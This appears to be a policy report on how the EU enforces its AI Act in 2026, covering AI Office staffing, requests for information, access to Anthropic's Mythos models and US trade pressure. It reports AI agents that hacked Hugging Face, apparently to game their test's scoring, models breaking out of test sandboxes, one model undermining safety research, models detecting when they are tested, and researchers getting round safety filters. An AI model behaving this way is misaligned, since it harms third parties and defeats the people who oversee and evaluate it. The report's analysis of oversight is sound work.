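South Korea offers better evidence of legal borrowing. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect in January 2026. Like the EU's AI Act, it places extra duties on uses such as medical care and hiring, requires labels on AI-generated content and makes large foreign companies appoint a local representative. Companies that train the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life and have a system for dealing with incidents.

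The Korean law cannot have copied the EU's final code, which came seven months later. The law's threshold for the largest models, 10^26 operations, matches the American figure, and its duty to manage those models' risks resembles what companies promised at the Seoul summit. The law therefore most resembles EU rules in the parts that matter least for frontier safety. Even for those parts, only the parliamentary record could show how much Korean legislators took from the EU. The maximum fine is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government said it would not impose any fines for at least the first year.

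## Whether the AI Office can check what developers tell it

Outsiders cannot check the confidential reports that frontier developers send the AI Office, but the office has the legal power to do so. In practice, its ability to check them depends mainly on whether it has enough staff who know how to test a model, and on how hard the Commission will press a company whose answers look incomplete.

### What the figures of 36 and 38 count

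Press reports put the AI Office's staff at anywhere from 35 to 145, mostly because they count different groups of people. In a reply to a Polish member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the whole office has more than 140 staff (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). They work in six units, some of which promote AI and have little to do with enforcement.

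The figure of 36 comes from *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) and counts only the unit that evaluates frontier models, officially called A3, or AI Safety. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which draws on a Politico report, gives 37, and Virkkunen's reply gave over 40. Departures or different ways of counting temporary staff could explain differences this small.

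Another unit, A2, handles regulation and compliance. According to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, the two units had 71 people between them when enforcement began, so A2 probably has about 35. A2 and the national authorities also enforce the AI Act, so some coverage is wrong to treat the 36 as everyone who enforces it in Europe.

AP reported on 31 July 2026 that the EU was expanding the AI Office with "an additional 38 people" who would begin monitoring AI companies. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) advertises about 40 posts in A2 and A3 that would open during 2027, if the budget allows. AP probably meant these posts, although it doesn't say so. If so, none of the 38 was at work when enforcement began, and some of them will be lawyers, paralegals and administrators. Adding 36 and 38 to get a team of 74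 model testers would be a mistake.

### Pay, nationality and the comparison with Britain

The AI Office has trouble recruiting. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found in 2025 that the office advertised salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, with very little tax. Technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. The posts for 2027 start with a one-year contract, which the Commission can extend to six years in total, so a researcher who accepts the lower pay also gives up job security.

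Only EU citizens can apply for jobs at the AI Office, and many of the best European researchers have moved to the United States or prefer London or Paris to Brussels. Hiring takes months, partly because of an informal preference for balancing nationalities, and some candidates have taken other jobs while waiting.

Unit A3 had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025, while it was preparing to enforce the rules. Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, has led it since January 2026. The experienced staff under him include Simon Möller, who came from Google, according to tportal. Virkkunen said most of the unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity.

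Britain's AI Security Institute is much bigger than the AI Office. It had around 250 employees in August 2025, about 90 of them technical. It began with £100 million, more than twice the €46.5 million that Transformer reports for the AI Office. These figures are over a year old and the budgets cover different kinds of work, so the comparison is rough. The institute can pay more than the normal civil service rate and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. At least two AI Office employees moved there in 2025.

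The British institute has no AI law to enforce, so its staff can concentrate on tests and research. The AI Office also has to handle complaints and prepare cases that would hold up in court. But the institute depends on companies' goodwill for access to their models, as the AI Office did until August 2026. The AI Office can now demand access, though it has fewer people than the institute who could use that power.

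### What a unit of 36 could check

Suppose that half of A3's 36 people test models, that each works 220 days a year, and that developers release 40 models a year that need attention. The numbers are invented, apart from the 36. Each model would get

18 × 220 ÷ 40 = 99 days of work

That is about five people for the twenty working days that the code recommends giving outside evaluators. The code requires developers to assess four risks for every model, so each risk would get roughly one specialist. Five people could read a developer's report closely and repeat some of its tests, but they could do little searching of their own for dangers the developer had missed.

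Repeating tests can catch false reporting quite well. If a report contains 50 results, five of them wrong, and the AI Office repeats ten chosen at random, the chance that it misses all five is

45/50 × 44/49 × … × 36/41 ≈ 31%

Random checks would catch at least one wrong result 69% of the time, which may be enough to deter a developer that risks a fine. They are much less useful against a developer that ran too few tests or made little effort to draw out what its model can do, because every result in its report could be accurate while the report as a whole was misleading.

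Outsiders can help with that problem. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and a secure tool for whistleblowers. An employee could tell the AI Office that the company skipped an important test, which no random check would reveal. The office also has a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford, who will support its work on testing. Filling that job took about a year and a half after applications closed in December 2024.

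The evaluators also need a secure place to work, because a frontier model's parameters would be very valuable to a thief. In May 2026, journalists asked a spokesperson how the Commission would protect any model it received, and he gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. The July regulation on access lets evaluators work on the developer's own infrastructure instead, but they would then have to trust that the developer had given them the same model it sells. The AI Office could avoid some of that dependence by having its own secure test facility, but it would have to protect the facility against theft.

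### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI, AI agents running on two of the company's models broke into Hugging Face and reached the systems that run its live service. METR counted about 1,200 agents in the evaluation. OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, but they exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

Stan's report, from the same month, said the agents attacked Hugging Face to cheat on their test. METR's investigation in August came to a slightly different conclusion, that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored. Neither explanation involves a person telling them to attack.

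According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but the company did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. A rule that gives developers a few days to report an incident after they learn of it could not have produced a warning during the attack.

Other developers had similar failures. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had hacked three organisations during tests. By October, Virkkunen was also citing incidents at Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models, according to Punto Informatico. The agents' targets included European, Australian and American websites.

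### From private briefings to formal questions

On 31 July, two days before its enforcement powers began, the Commission said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told it about their incidents before they became public. The attack in OpenAI's case was already known, so the Commission presumably meant that OpenAI had told it before the company's role became public. Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026) quotes officials who expected more information from both companies and left open whether to follow up formally. The briefings are decent evidence that a year of informal talks had got the companies into the habit of contacting the Commission.

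The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler is a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, so he may well have seen the requests, and his date is probably more accurate. But the office may have sent them in batches.

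Some of the requests were about how developers secure their models, use independent evaluators and monitor models after release, all of which concern safety. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data and had stayed out of the informal talks. According to Mondaq, these companies were asked about copyright and training data. News reports often mention them together with the safety questions, which makes the safety inquiry look larger than it was. The news site Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients.

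Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". When the AI Office sends a simple request about a finished AI system, the company can decline to answer, but it risks a fine if its reply is misleading. Model providers seem to have less choice, since the Commission can also fine them for ignoring a request, according to Mondaq.

For more than a month, the Commission would not name any recipients. In October it confirmed that OpenAI and Anthropic were among them, AWP reported. Punto Informatico overstated this by calling it an investigation, since in November Virkkunen still spoke of investigations as something the Commission could open later.

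The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions on 6 November. Virkkunen told journalists this in Lisbon a few days later, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The office asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and what had happened in Europe. It also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. The office was still analysing the replies to its August requests.

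Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the reports did not give the Commission an overall picture. She admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. One reason she gave was that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing.

That explanation is plausible, given how long OpenAI took to identify its own agents, but there are other possibilities. A company might know about an incident and decide that it was not serious enough to report, or that the Act did not cover it. The AI Office could distinguish between these explanations by asking when the company first knew about each case that appeared in the press.

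Press reports can also help the AI Office estimate how many incidents it has missed. Suppose developers have reported 20 incidents, and journalists have independently found ten, eight of which are among the 20. Developers have then reported 80% of the incidents that journalists found. If they also reported 80% of all incidents, the total is 20 ÷ 0.8 = 25. The office knows of 22, so three remain unknown outside the companies. The true number would probably be higher, because journalists and companies are both more likely to report dramatic attacks.

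### Whether the Act applies to a model in testing

The Commission's questions about escaped agents depend on a disputed reading of the law. The AI Act exempts testing before release, so some legal experts conclude that it doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing. But the official said the Act applies if a model gets out and affects the EU market, and that this had happened with Hugging Face.

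The Act's wording seems to favour developers. Letting an agent break into a server does not count as placing a model on the market, and the exemption for testing has no clause ending it when a test goes wrong.

The Commission has a better argument from the exemption's purpose, which is to let companies experiment without paperwork as long as the experiment affects nobody else. An attack on another company's live systems is hard to describe as an experiment of that kind.

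The Commission may not need to win this argument in the Hugging Face case. Stan calls one of the two models, Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU at the time, its duty to report incidents applied anyway. The dispute matters more for a model that no customer has ever used. According to Arab48, Virkkunen told reporters in October that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. That position is much easier to defend for a model the company sells or is about to sell.

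Even if the courts accepted the Commission's reading, the AI Act would apply only once containment had failed. The AI Office could then question the developer and perhaps fine it, but it could not have required a more secure test beforehand. The threat of a fine would still give developers a reason to contain their agents better. OpenAI and Anthropic have not forced a court ruling on that reading so far, and by November the companies that received the August safety questions had answered them.

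### What the open letters asked for

In 2026, eight think tanks and dozens of experts wrote to the Commission to ask for 160 staff by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), a short Czech summary. Lawfare reports that a study by Pour Demain, a think tank, set the same target for supervising general-purpose models. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* says the job will probably take more than 150 people, and Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 in the compliance and safety units.

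If the Commission fills all 40 of the advertised posts and nobody leaves, those two units will have about 111 people at the end of 2027, up from 71. Reaching 160 by 2030 would then require about 16 more people a year, which looks possible if the Commission can find them. The 2030 date is more of a problem, since developers are likely to release several more generations of models before then.

The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain organised a letter to the European Council in November, joined by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two members of the European Parliament. According to Uuk's summary, they want the Commission to follow up its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to be able to verify companies' claims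 about computing power and test results.

Claims about computing power are probably the easier of the two to check. Say a developer declares that it trained a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, just under the Act's threshold of 10^25. Its data-centre records show that 10,000 chips worked on the model for 60 days, or about 5.2 million seconds, and each chip performs around 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Then

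10^4 × (4 × 10^14) × (5.2 × 10^6) ≈ 2.1 × 10^25

which is more than twice the threshold. The developer may have a good explanation, such as failed runs that it started again from scratch, but one person with the right records could spot the discrepancy in an afternoon. Verifying test results takes far more work, because the evaluators need the model itself.

Nicolas Moës of The Future Society, one of the letter's organisers, is also vice-chair of the AI Office's scientific panel. Some of the pressure for tougher enforcement therefore comes from people the office has chosen to advise it.

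### The case for a cautious start

The Commission has reasons to go slowly. Companies tell a regulator more when they don't expect every admission to end in a fine, and the private briefings in July are an example. The Commission says in its enforcement FAQ that the AI Office has used its talks with developers to improve how they assess and reduce systemic risks. Mätzler, who saw that first year from the companies' side, calls the approach very cooperative.

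A badly chosen first case could do lasting damage. If the Commission fined OpenAI over Hugging Face and the Court of Justice ruled that the Act did not cover the test, other developers would know that the Act did not apply to their unreleased models. A full investigation would also occupy much of a 36-person unit while new models kept arriving.

Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS against basing enforcement on headlines, because the Commission might devote all its resources to cybersecurity and loss of control and neglect the other risks. Her argument is more about priorities than speed, but it also counts against rushing to respond to each new incident.

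*The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by early October critics inside the EU were unhappy with both the AI Office's pace and its resources. Their complaint has grown stronger since, because the AI Office asked its first questions in August and was still studying the answers in November. A frontier model can be out of date before such an exchange is finished.

By early December 2026, the Commission had publicly used only its power to request information. It had not announced any formal evaluation of a model, order for interim measures, or request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model. It had not fined any provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act.

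The arguments for caution are convincing about fines but apply much less to evaluations. The Commission can test a model without accusing anyone of breaking the law, and it could avoid the dispute over testing by starting with a model already on sale. The AI Office would also find out whether its staff can do the work before it has to rely on them in an emergency.

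## Who decides whether Europe sees the most capable models

The AI Office can demand to test a model that is on sale in the EU, but in April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, which it would not sell to the public anywhere. Anthropic shared it only with selected organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their systems before attackers had anything similar. The EU spent the next five months trying to get access to a Mythos model. The dispute is a good test of how much power the EU's rules and market give it over a foreign developer.

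### From the April release to the American order

Anthropic chose 12 American technology companies as its main partners and also gave about 40 other organisations access to Mythos, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe, and only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic. The talks gave the BSI some insight into how the model worked but no chance to test it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would not comment. The AI Office was already in contact with Anthropic about the code of practice, but did not answer when asked whether it had access to Mythos.

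Britain's AI Security Institute had already tested the model, and it published its results within about a week of Anthropic's announcement. It found a significant jump in hacking ability, though it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems. An Anthropic executive said on 16 April that British banks would get the model within a week, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026).

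In May the institute tested a newer version on its two cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to break into. The model completed one range in six of ten attempts and the other in three of ten, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. No model had completed the second range before. EU officials could read these results but not run their own tests. Markéta Gregorová, a Czech Green member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to use its market and regulatory power to get access "at any cost and as quickly as possible", according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament calls on EU to invest in developing European alternatives*.

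Anthropic offered ENISA access to Mythos in late May. HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*, a Hungarian article that draws on CNBC, reports that Anthropic had to ask the US government for special permission, and that Washington generally opposed sharing the model with foreigners. The offer started months of argument over what kind of access ENISA would get, according to *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a Bloomberg report republished by Business Standard.

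In June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with filters that block risky requests, and Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Soon after, researchers found a way round the filters, and the US government imposed export controls on both models, according to news.at's *Anthropic gibt Claude Fable 5.2 für alle frei*. The Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone until the government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

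Some organisations kept the older Mythos Preview throughout the US order. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) names two, Dragos and Cisco, both American, and says that ENISA was cut off. ENISA was still negotiating with Anthropic, so it probably lost an offer of access rather than a model it was already using. After the order ended, Europeans could use Fable again, but Bloomberg reported that foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained unresolved.

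Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the order and its reversal as part of a shift towards "ad hoc government control" of AI. On 2 June, President Trump had asked developers to submit models voluntarily for 30 days of safety testing before general release. American officials could therefore expect early access to new models while Europeans were still negotiating over existing ones.

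### ENISA gets Mythos 5 but not Mythos 5.1

The European Commission responded on 7 July with an action plan on cybersecurity and AI. In its summary, it promised to work with ENISA on a blueprint for secure access to advanced models. The plan included no new legislation, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*. Bertuzzi (2026), in *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models*, described the plan as mostly recommendations and said Brussels was still relying on negotiation to get American models.

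ENISA eventually gained access to Mythos 5 through negotiation. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed the access on 10 September and said the agency was testing the model. Press accounts differ on how long this took because they count from different dates. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) counts three months from the release of Mythos 5, while BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) counts five, roughly the time since Anthropic announced the first Mythos.

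By then, Mythos 5 was no longer the latest version. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, and Regnier said ENISA would not have access to it. On 9 November Anthropic released Mythos 5.2, again only to vetted organisations, and a public version called Fable 5.2. The Commission does not appear to have announced whether ENISA has received Mythos 5.2.

| Model | Britain's AI Security Institute | ENISA |
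|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | Published test results within about a week | No known access in April; offer in late May |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Results appeared in Anthropic's own report on the model | Access confirmed on 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release, according to press reports | No access as of 10 September |
| Mythos 5.2 (9 November) | Tested the underlying model before release | No known announcement by early December |

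The table compares two different kinds of access. The British institute has usually tested Anthropic's models before release, when its findings can still affect what the company does. For example, it found that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to undermine safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. ENISA received the same model three months after launch, too late to influence the release, but it can still use the model to learn what attackers may soon be able to do.

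Test results for one version can also be a poor guide to the next. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's results from a deliberately weakened test environment where most tasks could only be solved by breaking out. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the environment in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. Meanwhile, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, said Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities.

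If those claims are right, an agency that has only Mythos 5 will overestimate how readily the newest model escapes and underestimate how well it finds flaws. The agency also can't check the claims. Anthropic says the 5.2 models are more likely than its other recent models to suspect that they are being tested, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use. That is another reason to want outside testers with their own methods.

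### What the delay cost Europe

Some of the early partners reported at least 129,000 verified software vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). The consultancy Booz Allen said one analyst had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team several months. The partners did the counting themselves, and Anthropic has not published how serious the vulnerabilities were or how many the owners fixed.

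Europeans share some of this benefit even without access. When Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, it protects users in Lisbon as well as Chicago. Lack of access matters more for software that mainly Europeans use, such as a regional hospital's records system, because an American partner has little reason to check it for flaws.

Europe might have struggled to use earlier access. Help Net Security's *EU cyber scores look healthy* (2026) reports an ENISA survey in which 45% of IT service providers took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. Suppose ENISA finds a flaw on the day it gets a model. If it gets access in early June and a provider takes three months to patch, the flaw is fixed in early September. If it gets access in early September and the provider takes one week, the flaw is fixed about a week later. For a provider that slow, patching quickly would have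 helped almost as much as ENISA getting Mythos 5 at launch, and it doesn't require anybody's permission.

### How OpenAI handled European access

OpenAI gave the EU access with much less public argument. HWSW reports that by early June OpenAI had been working with the EU for about a month under what it called an EU Cyber Action Plan, which offers defensive tools to trusted organisations. When Regnier confirmed in September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, then Anthropic's second-newest model, he added that the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

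The comparison is limited because neither the Commission's statement nor the press accounts describe the terms of access. ENISA would learn much less about hacking from Astra with its public safeguards than from a version without them. But the Commission presented the two grants of access as comparable, and OpenAI's grant involved no similar public dispute.

Commercial motives probably explain part of the difference. HWSW cites analysts who think OpenAI's early cooperation could become a competitive advantage as complying with different countries' rules grows more important. American policy probably played a part too. The June order applied to Anthropic's models, and OpenAI kept selling GPT-5.5 in Europe while Fable 5 was unavailable. ENISA could get one American company's models while it was stuck negotiating over another's, under the same EU law and with the same staff, so whatever the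 EU lacked did not make every developer refuse.

### Why Britain saw the models earlier

Hosting Google DeepMind does not seem to directly help Britain get models from other companies. Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and there are no reports that having Mistral got France early access to Mythos. DeepMind does help indirectly, because the British institute has hired some of its researchers.

Technical skill is a better explanation, because developers learn something useful from skilled testers. By April 2026 the institute had tested at least 16 models, three of them before public launch, according to The Decoder. France and Spain also have AI institutes, but neither they nor the AI Office had a comparable record with American laboratories.

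Britain's institute also cannot fine companies. Bertuzzi's article, which Outsourcing Today republished, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic preferred to have the institute evaluate their models because it has no regulatory power. A company can quietly fix an embarrassing weakness that the institute finds, whereas the AI Office may have to open a case if it discovers the same weakness. ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act either, but it is an EU agency, and companies might still worry about where its findings would end up.

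Britain had also cultivated both Washington and Anthropic. It signed an agreement with the United States on testing advanced models in 2024. In February 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic, shortly after refusing to sign the Paris summit's declaration. Fortune (2025) described the institute's new mission as part of a strategy of aligning with President Trump. Good relations plausibly won Britain access, since HWSW reported that Washington had to approve sharing Mythos with the EU, but none of this proves it.

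Mythos 5.1 complicates all these explanations. The Financial Times reported in September that Anthropic had not given the British institute the model before release, although it had given American organisations comparable access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) calls this the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* claims more broadly that no developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, which is hard to reconcile with The Decoder's count of only three models tested before launch. An unnamed source also told Bloomberg that the institute did not have Mythos 5.1.

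Anthropic gave no reason. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reports that British officials feared Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. Yet in November the institute tested Mythos 5.2 before release. The institute's skill, its lack of legal powers and Britain's treaty ties can't have changed much between June and November, but it lost access and then regained it. Those advantages may explain why Britain is usually ahead of the EU, but they did not guarantee access to any particular model, because Anthropic or Washington still made that decision.

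### Whether the EU lacked leverage because Mythos was not on sale

Laura Caroli, who helped draft the AI Act, told Politico in April that the EU was on the sidelines because Anthropic had not released Mythos on the market. Under the Act, a company makes a model available when it supplies it for use in the EU in the course of business, even for free. Giving Mythos to even one company for use in Europe could therefore have brought it under the rules. Because the law covers a model only once Europeans receive it, developers have a reason to leave them out of early trials.

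Gregorová's demand that the EU use its market power faces the same difficulty. Anthropic's sales of other models in Europe gave the EU leverage, but the Act does not let the Commission restrict one model because its developer won't share another. In October, Virkkunen said that a system its own maker calls very dangerous should not go on the market, according to Таралеж's *ЕС търси информация от OpenAI и Antropik за скорошни кибератаки*. A developer that follows this sensible safety advice also keeps the system outside the AI Office's legal powers.

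This explanation fits April well but November poorly. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share one underlying model and differ mainly in how strictly their filters block requests. The AI Act regulates the underlying model, so if Fable 5.2 is on sale in the EU, the AI Office can seek access to that model, including its parameters. Anthropic could argue that Mythos is a separate model, but its own description of the two would make that difficult.

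BDM writes that ENISA's access to Mythos 5 fell under Article 55 of the Act. That seems mistaken, since the power to evaluate models comes from Article 92 and belongs to the Commission. Regnier credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, which sounds like a voluntary arrangement. The Commission's new powers had begun five weeks earlier and may have encouraged Anthropic to agree. But if they were decisive, it is odd that ENISA didn't get Mythos 5.1 as well.

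On this view, if the next restricted model has a public version, the AI Office should be able to get it by legal demand, even if ENISA's talks fail. If it doesn't, the EU will have to wait for an invitation. The Commission could test the first prediction now by evaluating the model behind Fable 5.2.

### Whether a secure test facility would have been enough

Ieva Ilves, an adviser to Ukraine's digital ministry, puts more of the blame on Europe. In a May article for the think tank CEPA, she called Europe's exclusion from Mythos a "rational choice" by Anthropic. She thought the company might be avoiding the AI Act by keeping the model in a closed preview, and that Washington no longer fully trusted its allies. But she thought the decisive difference was that Britain had a working test body with secure procedures, while the EU had only legal authority.

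Her point about fines is the weakest, because Anthropic had accepted the same duties for its other models and signed the code, and it did not offer Mythos to the American public either. Her point about facilities is much stronger. A model that finds thousands of vulnerabilities is dangerous to hand to an agency that might lose it, and any developer would ask where the agency planned to store the findings. Ilves wants a secure European facility, a confidential route for testing under the AI Act, and agreements with the United States, Britain, Ukraine and other democracies.

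How much a trusted facility would help depends on who else has to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic has a 50% chance of agreeing to share a new model with the EU, and that Washington has a 60% chance of allowing it if Anthropic agrees. The EU then has a 30% chance of getting the model. A facility that raised Anthropic's figure to 90% would raise the EU's chance to 54%, but even certain agreement from Anthropic would raise it only to 60% unless Washington also became more willing. A facility might help with that, since American officials also worry about theft, but the June order cut off foreigners by nationality, not by how well they could protect a model.

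If Ilves is right, ENISA will keep waiting months for each restricted model until the EU has a facility that developers trust, and then the delays will shrink. A member state that built such a facility first would get models before Brussels does. ENISA got Astra from OpenAI without one, which counts against the strict version of her argument, that access requires a trusted facility.

### Whether negotiation worked

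The Commission can fairly say it got what it asked for, though late. In April, only one of the eight European agencies Politico spoke to confirmed it was in talks with Anthropic. By September, ENISA was testing leading models from two American companies, and the EU had not fined anyone or given up its rules. The EU also gained this access despite an American export order, which diplomacy with Anthropic could not have prevented.

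But Anthropic chose which version to share and when. An agreement that covers one model is worth little if the EU has to start again for the next. If negotiation succeeded, the terms agreed for Mythos 5 should make later access faster. ENISA waited three months for that model, so getting Mythos 5.2 before early February 2027 would be an improvement. Getting the next version before release would be a much bigger improvement and would match the access Anthropic has usually given Britain.

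By 1 December, Anthropic had announced that Claude models not yet available to the public had solved some of the mathematical problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two encryption standards designed to withstand future quantum computers. EU digital ministers discussed AI safety that day, according to Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic*. Hungary had proposed requiring independent evaluators inside frontier laboratories, who could see such models before they went on sale. Germany's Karsten Wildberger took calls to slow development seriously but said the decision was not Europe's to make, because Europe was still trying to catch up.

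The AI Office probably can't demand access to these models while they are still in testing. If the British institute tests them first and ENISA gets them months after launch, the EU's position will have improved little since April. If ENISA gets them before release, negotiation will have achieved more than its critics expected. If American agencies get them before release but neither ENISA nor the British institute does, British officials will have been right to worry about Washington, and building a better laboratory in Europe won't be enough to secure access.

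## Whether American pressure makes market access unusable as leverage

The US government had a say in whether Europe saw Mythos, and it can also penalize Europe for enforcing its own laws. If it answers every serious order against an American developer with tariffs, the EU may decide that using market access as leverage costs too much. The AI Act offers little evidence on this, because the Commission has not yet ordered a developer to do anything costly. There is more evidence from two older laws, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which limits how the largest online platforms can treat competitors, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), which covers illegal and harmful content online. The Commission has fined American companies under both since President Trump returned to office.

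### Tariffs, visas and chips

In February 2025, Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or rules burden American companies. Two months later, the Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the DMA. Trump threatened tariffs again that August, and eleven days later the Commission fined Google €2.95 billion over its advertising business. Reuters reported that the Commission had delayed the Google decision for a few days while waiting for Washington to cut tariffs on European cars. Trump responded to the fine with another tariff threat, according to Mint's *Google hit with $1 billion EU fine over search, play store breaches*.

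In December 2025, the Commission fined X, Elon Musk's social network, €120 million under the DSA. The State Department responded by barring five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA. The US Trade Representative (USTR) also named European companies that could face fees or restrictions, including Mistral. The Commission condemned the visa bans, and a month later it opened a new investigation into X over its chatbot, Grok.

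Breton had already left office, so banning him did not disrupt the Commission's work. A ban on serving AI Office staff could be more disruptive, since they may need to visit a laboratory in California to test a model on its developer's own computers. *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* (Dourou, 2026) reports that the United States announced in September 2026 that it would join Musk's legal challenge to the fine. This approach is much milder than a ban, since it at least accepts that European judges should decide the matter.

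Trump's August 2025 threat also covered exports of American chips. ECFR writes that he had used the threat of chip restrictions to make the EU weaken its digital rules. That was clearly his aim, but there is little evidence that it worked. The Commission fined Google soon afterwards, and Trump does not appear to have carried out the threat. The EU had just said, as part of its trade deal with him, that it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, so Nvidia would have lost a large customer if he had cut off exports.

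In June 2026, Trump threatened a 100% tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes on digital services, according to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*. By November, European Council president António Costa was still proposing an EU-wide tax on companies with more than €750 million in worldwide revenue and at least €50 million in Europe, as TechCentral.ie's *White House opposes proposed European tax on Big Tech* reports. But any EU tax needs the agreement of all 27 governments, and Ireland, Sweden, Malta and the Netherlands are reluctant. Washington therefore needs to win over only one government to stop the tax, whereas stopping a fine requires changing the Commission's mind.

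The EU carried on in each of these cases, which suggests that the threats do not work very well. The effect of American pressure is probably bigger than this list suggests, though, because outsiders see the fines the Commission imposed but rarely the cases it dropped or never opened, or the larger fines it considered.

### The fine on Google

On 21 July 2026, American lawmakers urged Trump to open a trade investigation into the DMA and DSA (Stanciuc, *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*, 2026). Two days later, the Commission fined Google €890 million under the DMA: €460 million for favouring its own services in search results, and €430 million for stopping app developers from steering customers to cheaper offers outside its app store. The search decision, the European Commission's *Case DMA.100193* (2026), covers services including shopping, flights, trains and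 places to stay. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, spoke of a "duty to defend rule of law" (The Irish Times, *EU fines Google €890m in test of Donald Trump's threats*, 2026).

The Commission was less defiant than that sounds. It opened the case in March 2024 and took 28 months to reach a decision, which came a month after the EU ratified its trade deal with Trump. The deal caps American tariffs on most European goods at 15%, and the Commission may have wanted it in place first. The fine was also small, at roughly 0.25% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which is about $400 billion. The DMA allows fines of up to 10%.

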